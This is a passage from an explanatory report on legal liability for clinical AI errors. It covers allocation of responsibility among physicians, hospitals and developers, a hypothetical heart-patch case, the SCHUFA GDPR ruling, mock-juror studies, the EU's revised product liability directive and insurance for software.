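The weakness of this position is that a company could leave liability with the doctor by selling its software as advisory rather than "autonomous", even if it designed the software for one-click acceptance.

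Pan and colleagues argue instead that responsibility should follow operational control. Physicians would answer for judgements about individual patients; institutions for local validation, workflow and performance monitoring; and developers for the model's design, updates and known limitations. This avoids blaming a physician for a fault in the system and works for both advisory and autonomous software.

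Assigning responsibility also requires evidence about who controlled what. In discussing surgical robots, Santangelo and colleagues warn that without compatible audit trails, it may be practically impossible to reconstruct what caused an injury. Hydari and Muzaffar add that an organisation that moves a task to another may remain responsible for the result. In their theory, this tends to happen when the output is expensive to verify or when professional rules and contracts make responsibility hard to transfer. A clinic could therefore buy an interpretation from an outside AI service and still have to defend the treatment that followed.

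On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that resembles this third position. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that protecting patients requires each party to be accountable for its own part.

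The last position is that **developers should be accountable for generative AI devices**. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to take this position, Vaidya reported. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also called for manufacturer accountability, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). In earlier comments to the FDA, hospitals and medical groups had similarly argued that monitoring AI devices after sale was the manufacturers' job, MedTech Dive reported.

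One company may build a general-purpose model and another may turn it into a medical device, so "developer" could mean either one here. The FDA's August discussion paper raises the idea of letting model developers file confidential information with the agency, but device companies would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

The FDA also has limited power to give provider groups what they want. It can make a manufacturer test and monitor a device, but it does not award compensation to patients or decide whether a doctor was negligent. Protection from lawsuits would have to come mainly from legislatures and courts. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors, too, are now seeking a liability shield.

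Doctors and hospitals have an interest in moving liability to AI makers. The AMA's position is also awkward, because the association wants physicians to keep final authority while limiting what they answer for. These aims are compatible if physicians answer for their own judgement and makers answer for faults that physicians could not have seen. They are harder to reconcile when a physician could have seen the fault but had no time to look.

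### One patch, two errors

A hypothetical case shows how much the positions differ. A 72-year-old woman wears the heart patch. Its signal software, which runs under automation, misclassifies a burst of dangerous heart rhythm as interference, so nobody gets an alert. An hour later the rhythm returns, and she faints and breaks her wrist.

The following week the patch correctly detects atrial fibrillation. The urgency program, which only advises, rates it routine because it missed an earlier stroke in her record. Her cardiologist could have found that stroke by opening the record, but the hospital has cut the time for each alert from two minutes to one. The cardiologist accepts the rating, and a month later the patient has a second stroke.

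| Position | Missed rhythm (automated) | Wrong urgency rating (advisory) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians answer for outputs they act on | Nobody, because no physician received an output | The cardiologist |
| Makers answer for autonomous AI | The maker, if the clinic used the patch properly | Mainly the cardiologist |
| Responsibility follows control | The maker, and the hospital if it skipped local testing | The maker for the rating, the hospital for the time limit, and the cardiologist for not opening the record |
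| Developers answer for the device | The maker | The maker |

The last row stretches the provider groups' position a little, since the patch's software may not be generative.

The traditional position fails on the first error. The second position handles that error well but makes the cardiologist answer for the effects of the hospital's time limit. Making the developer answer for everything is simple for the patient, but the hospital could then cut the time again without having to answer for the results.

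Dividing responsibility by how much each party controlled fits the facts best but is the hardest to apply. There is no formula for converting a bad rating, a short time limit and an unopened record into percentages of blame, and the patient may have to sue three parties who blame each other. A sensible compromise, which some legal systems already allow, would let her recover full compensation from one party, who could then reclaim shares from the others.

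She would also have to prove that each error caused her injury. An alert an hour before she fainted might have brought help in time, but an alert ten seconds before would not, even if the software was defective. For the stroke, she would probably argue that a correct rating would have led to a prescription for a blood thinner. These drugs prevent roughly two-thirds of strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. That figure would help her in a court that asks whether treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

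### When a score counts as a decision

The cardiologist's one-minute limit gave an advisory rating nearly final authority. In a case about credit, Europe's highest court addressed a similar gap between official role and actual use.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

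The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU court worried that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, would not count as having made a decision.

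In clinical AI terms, the court considered effective authority as well as declared authority. Its reasoning could apply to a hospital where staff nearly always follow a score that determines who gets a scan or a bed. It is less likely to apply to a doctor who examines the patient, orders tests and treats the score as one finding among several.

SCHUFA calculated the score and another company used it, whereas a hospital often runs the software on its own patients' data. The hospital would then be responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that troubled the court would be smaller.

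The ruling also does not settle who pays for a missed diagnosis. When an exception permits an automated decision, the GDPR generally gives people safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest it. It also sets stricter conditions for decisions that use health data. A hospital that wrongly described a tool as advisory could therefore breach privacy law without harming anyone. A patient injured by the tool would still have to rely mainly on malpractice or product law.

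### Blame and the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the passengers, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

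One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame still went to the operators.

A radiologist who signs hundreds of AI reports a day could be in the same position. Writing about labour wards, Santangelo and colleagues consider a nominal power to override software insufficient if staffing, time pressure or the interface makes critical review unrealistic. But Elish's evidence consists of case histories, which cannot show how often such blame is misplaced. Some supervisors have the time and information to catch an error but fail to look.

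Experiments with mock jurors give a partial test. Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment on saved and deleted AI results, and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Their paper, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, reports how often participants sided with the patient:

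| What the radiologist missed | No AI | The AI missed it too | The AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist received only slightly less blame when the AI also missed the abnormality, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The radiologist looked much worse when the AI had found it. The first result fits Elish's argument fairly well.

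The results also give radiologists a reason to follow every warning, even from software that often raises false alarms. Telling participants how often the AI's warnings were wrong made them more lenient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A hospital could therefore give its staff some protection by recording the software's error rates.

An earlier experiment suggests that jurors also care whether the treatment is standard. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the physician, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care gave no similar protection.

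In both experiments, participants read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The experiments also focused on the physician, so they cannot show how a jury would divide blame among a doctor, a hospital and a software company in the same trial.

### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, a revised directive makes it easier for patients in the EU to claim against software makers. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

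Because it is difficult to see inside a complex product, the directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be right.

Two provisions matter especially for advisory software. First, a maker is no less liable to the patient when someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. In the patch case, the woman could claim her full loss from the maker if the urgency program was defective, even though the cardiologist was careless too. The maker could then try to recover part of that sum from the hospital under national law.

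Second, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the directive's introductory text includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A warning label to check every output may therefore give a maker limited protection if the product's design encourages doctors to skip those checks.

These rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so for years hospitals will use some software covered by the old rules and some by the new. A substantial update can count as a new product, which could bring older software under the new rules. Claims against doctors will change less. Santangelo and colleagues point out that national law still governs causation and professional fault, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier.

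### Insurance for software

Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous AI should carry insurance so that they can pay compensation when they are responsible for an error. Doctronic told Politico in January 2026 that it had obtained malpractice insurance covering its prescribing software. This partly meets the AMA's recommendation, although the AMA opposes letting such software replace physicians.

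Software needs a different kind of liability insurance from a doctor because one software error can harm many patients at once. A common American policy for one physician pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty update injured 30 patients and each was owed $250,000, the claims would total $7.5 million, and that policy would cover less than half.

Malpractice insurance also does not normally compensate patients harmed by software that worked as described, because it normally pays only when someone is legally liable. A maker could promise to compensate patients for every serious misdiagnosis regardless of fault, but the cost could be high. If one screening in 10,000 led to a $300,000 payment, the promise would add $30 to the price of each test.
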